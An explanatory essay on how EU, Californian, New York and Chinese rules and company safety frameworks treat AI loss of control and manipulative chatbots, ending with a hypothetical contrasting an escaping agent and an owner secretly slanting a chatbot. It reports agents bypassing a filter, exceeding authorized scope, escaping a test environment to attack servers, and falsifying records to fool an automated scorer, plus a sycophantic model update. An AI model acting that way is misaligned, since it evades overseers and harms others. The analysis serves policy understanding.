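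Good Authority, a political science website, describes a survey in which killer-robot fiction had no significant effect on Americans in general but a strong effect on science-fiction fans. Such fiction could still affect defence policy if these fans are unusually common among the people who write that policy, though the survey didn't test this. *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* (2016) used a more direct method, interviewing leaders of the campaign against autonomous weapons and observing its events.

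A policy document can also open with dramatic stories about AI that don't affect the rest of it. *WHO and artificial intelligence* (Tucker, 2025) examines eight reports on future technology that the World Health Organization published between 2021 and 2024. Human-like or superintelligent AI appeared rarely, and only in introductions, where it made the subject seem urgent. The rest of the reports dealt with specific medical uses and problems such as poor data and bias.

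The origins of California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, are better documented. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill seeks to implement the recommendations of a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom set up after vetoing a stricter bill. A California Legislature analysis names three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the bill's sponsors. The law itself mentions concern about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. These documents show who supplied the ideas, which has to be inferred in the defence officials' case, but they don't show why legislators voted for them.

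### What European law covers

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the techniques lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

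The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI is broader than in the first draft, which covered only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups. Cohen (2023) argued that the proposed approach rightly targeted hidden influence but was poorly designed for manipulative AI. The final ban can also cover techniques that people notice but can't resist, according to the European Commission's explanation in *Recital 29*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that a company can break the ban without intending to manipulate anyone, but that the ban's conditions set a high threshold and are partly subjective.

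The Act also requires companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code lists four risks that every signatory must consider: loss of control, harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation means the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

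The code addresses both accounts, but it fits the autonomous-machine account better because it covers risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. An owner needs no advanced capability to remove an argument from a chatbot's answers. Signatories must also look for other risks, including threats to democratic processes and the concentration of power. These could include an owner slanting a chatbot's answers, but his own company would have to identify him as the risk. xAI signed the safety chapter in 2025, while Meta refused to sign the code.

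The experts who led the drafting of the chapter warned that enforcing the rules would take many more people, and they wanted the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They expected the duties on systemic risk to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but the Act's threshold is a tenth of California's and could soon cover hundreds of models.

The Digital Services Act comes closer to the information-infrastructure account because its toughest rules depend on reach. They apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these services to assess risks to elections, public debate and fundamental rights every year, and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The services must consider how their ranking systems contribute to the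 risks, and Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks, for example by changing the ranking.

In January 2025 the European Commission ordered X to keep internal records of changes to its ranking system for the rest of the year. Investigators need such records to tell a deliberate slant from an accidental one. That December the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading check marks, a poor advertising archive and denying data to researchers, but not for favouring anyone's politics.

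### American and Chinese rules

SB 53 closely follows the autonomous-machine account (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition covers deception that amounts to theft, but not changing people's political opinions.

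SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report "critical safety incidents". National Law Review notes that it also protects employees who report dangers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that nobody systematically checks whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on journalists and whistleblowers, or on the attorney general suspecting a violation. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain the incident reports through records requests, and that even state legislators may receive versions without the companies' trade secrets.

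In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied it, and the state attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Because SB 53 holds companies to their own promises, it may encourage them to promise fewer safeguards.

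New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, deals with a different part of the information-infrastructure account. Since January 2026 it has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. If users might mistake the chatbot for a person, the company must tell them it is AI. Companies must also remind children at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. The law protects users from some kinds of dependence but has no rule about political slant.

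China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on July 15, 2026, also address emotional dependence. A draft from December 2025 prohibited emotional manipulation and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It also required a security assessment once a service had a million registered users, a threshold based on reach rather than computing power. However, the government also decides which political values chatbots must uphold, so these rules may limit companies' power over what people perceive without limiting its own.

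### What companies track and when they stop

In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, listed persuasion as one of four dangers to measure before release. The April 2025 version removed it and kept biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

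The new framework's criteria help explain the change. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is measurable and could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. A slant that moves opinion by half a point a year would not meet most of these criteria, even if it lasted for decades.

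Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The company now looks for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. In the same update, it gave more attention to models that might resist people's attempts to direct or shut them down. But a test of how well a model manipulates people does not show whether the model's owner has told it to favour a candidate.

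The training pauses of 2026 were all responses to what agents had done or might do. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent in training had bypassed a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

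These pauses show that companies will give up some time and money when their agents misbehave. But the pauses were voluntary, and companies can change voluntary commitments. According to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026 to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. SB 53 had begun holding companies to their published frameworks a month earlier, but the timing alone doesn't show that the law was the reason.

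Companies have also reversed changes that affected users' judgment. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the chatbot too sycophantic. xAI removed an instruction from Grok that July. Both reversals followed public complaints. A company would face less pressure to undo a change that few people could see.

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. An auditor could check who changed a chatbot's political instructions, but only if the company assigned that task.

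### One escape and one secret edit

Suppose a large AI company in California has signed the EU code and has €20 billion in worldwide revenue. Its chatbot is part of a social network that the EU has designated as very large. In December 2026, an agent based on the company's publicly available model leaves its test environment, breaks into another company's servers and causes $20 million of damage but injures nobody. The same month, the owner secretly tells the chatbot to favour one party in its answers about politics.

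| | The agent escapes | The owner slants the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties in the EU | Reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Don't use harmful manipulation; assess and reduce risks to elections |
| Who must hear about it in the EU | The AI Office, within five days under the code | Nobody immediately, though risk assessments go to the Commission |
| Largest fine in the EU | 3 percent of revenue, or €600 million | 7 percent (€1.4 billion) under the AI Act, or 6 percent (€1.2 billion) under the Digital Services Act |
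| Main duties in California | Follow the company's safety framework and report critical incidents | None on the slant itself; don't deceive consumers |
| Who must hear about it in California | Probably nobody | Nobody |
| Largest penalty in California | $1 million per violation | None for the slant; $2,500 per violation for deceiving consumers |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets the deadline for reporting the escape. A company has five days from when it learns that its model was involved, which would have given OpenAI until July 25 after the July attack. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code itself isn't law, but a company that fails to report serious incidents at all can break the AI Act. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these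 models only since August 2, 2026.

The EU's position would be less clear if the agent ran on an unreleased research model, as most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a company could argue that it owed no report on a model it had never sold. But the code covers a model's whole life, including development.

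In California the company probably wouldn't have to report the break-in. The damage is only 2 percent of the $1 billion in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and damage from separate incidents can't be added together to reach that sum. Even if an agent copied its own model out of the company's computers, the company wouldn't automatically have to report it, because the law counts such a theft only if it kills or injures someone. The EU code treats this kind of copying as a serious breach that the company must report within five days.

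This reading matches what happened after the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, an official at California's emergency services office, told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He said this 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings about agents falsifying records. SB 53 does make it reportable when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. But the deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Someone could argue that the falsified records qualified, though most were small attempts to fool an automated scorer.

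If an incident qualifies, the company has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is roughly half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in €20 billion a year.

The secret edit could lead to a larger fine in the EU than the escape, but the violation would be much harder to prove. Under Article 5 of the AI Act, the Commission or a national authority would need evidence that the slanted answers were manipulative or deceptive, changed people's decisions and were likely to cause significant harm. Chatbots that openly argued for a presidential candidate moved support only slightly, and a subtler slant might have less effect.

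A case under the Digital Services Act would be easier to make because the Commission wouldn't have to show that the edit changed any votes. It could ask whether the company had assessed the risk to elections before the edit and what it did to reduce that risk, and it could demand internal records. If the chatbot were a separate app, the duties to assess and reduce risk would apply only if the Commission had designated it as very large. The AI Act also has stricter rules for AI meant to influence elections, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027.

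California law hardly restricts a chatbot's owner who edits its instructions to influence users' political opinions. Influence on opinion isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, and SB 243 covers companion chatbots. Another state law bans using bots to influence votes while hiding that they are bots, but users know that a chatbot is a bot. A 2024 law requires companies to describe their training data, which doesn't include edited instructions. The owner could face a penalty for deceiving consumers if he had advertised the chatbot as politically neutral. The federal order on "woke AI" would matter only if he also sold the model to a federal agency.

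One reason for this gap is the US First Amendment, which protects speech from government control. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression. Courts haven't settled how far this applies to chatbots, but a law requiring balanced answers would almost certainly face a legal challenge. A good argument for this protection is that a government that could punish a slanted chatbot would also decide what counts as slanted.

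A disclosure rule would avoid part of that problem. SB 53 already gives a company 30 days to publish and explain a major change to its safety framework. A similar rule could cover changes to a chatbot's political instructions without telling the company what the chatbot may say. The deadline would have to be shorter, because a 30-day limit would let an owner who changed the instructions on October 20 keep quiet until November 19, after an American election in early November.

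Such a rule would still miss changes made through training, and a company might argue that the law was forcing it to speak. Officials could also use the published changes to pressure owners whose politics they disliked. But keeping the changes secret wouldn't prevent that pressure, and it would keep voters from seeing the result.
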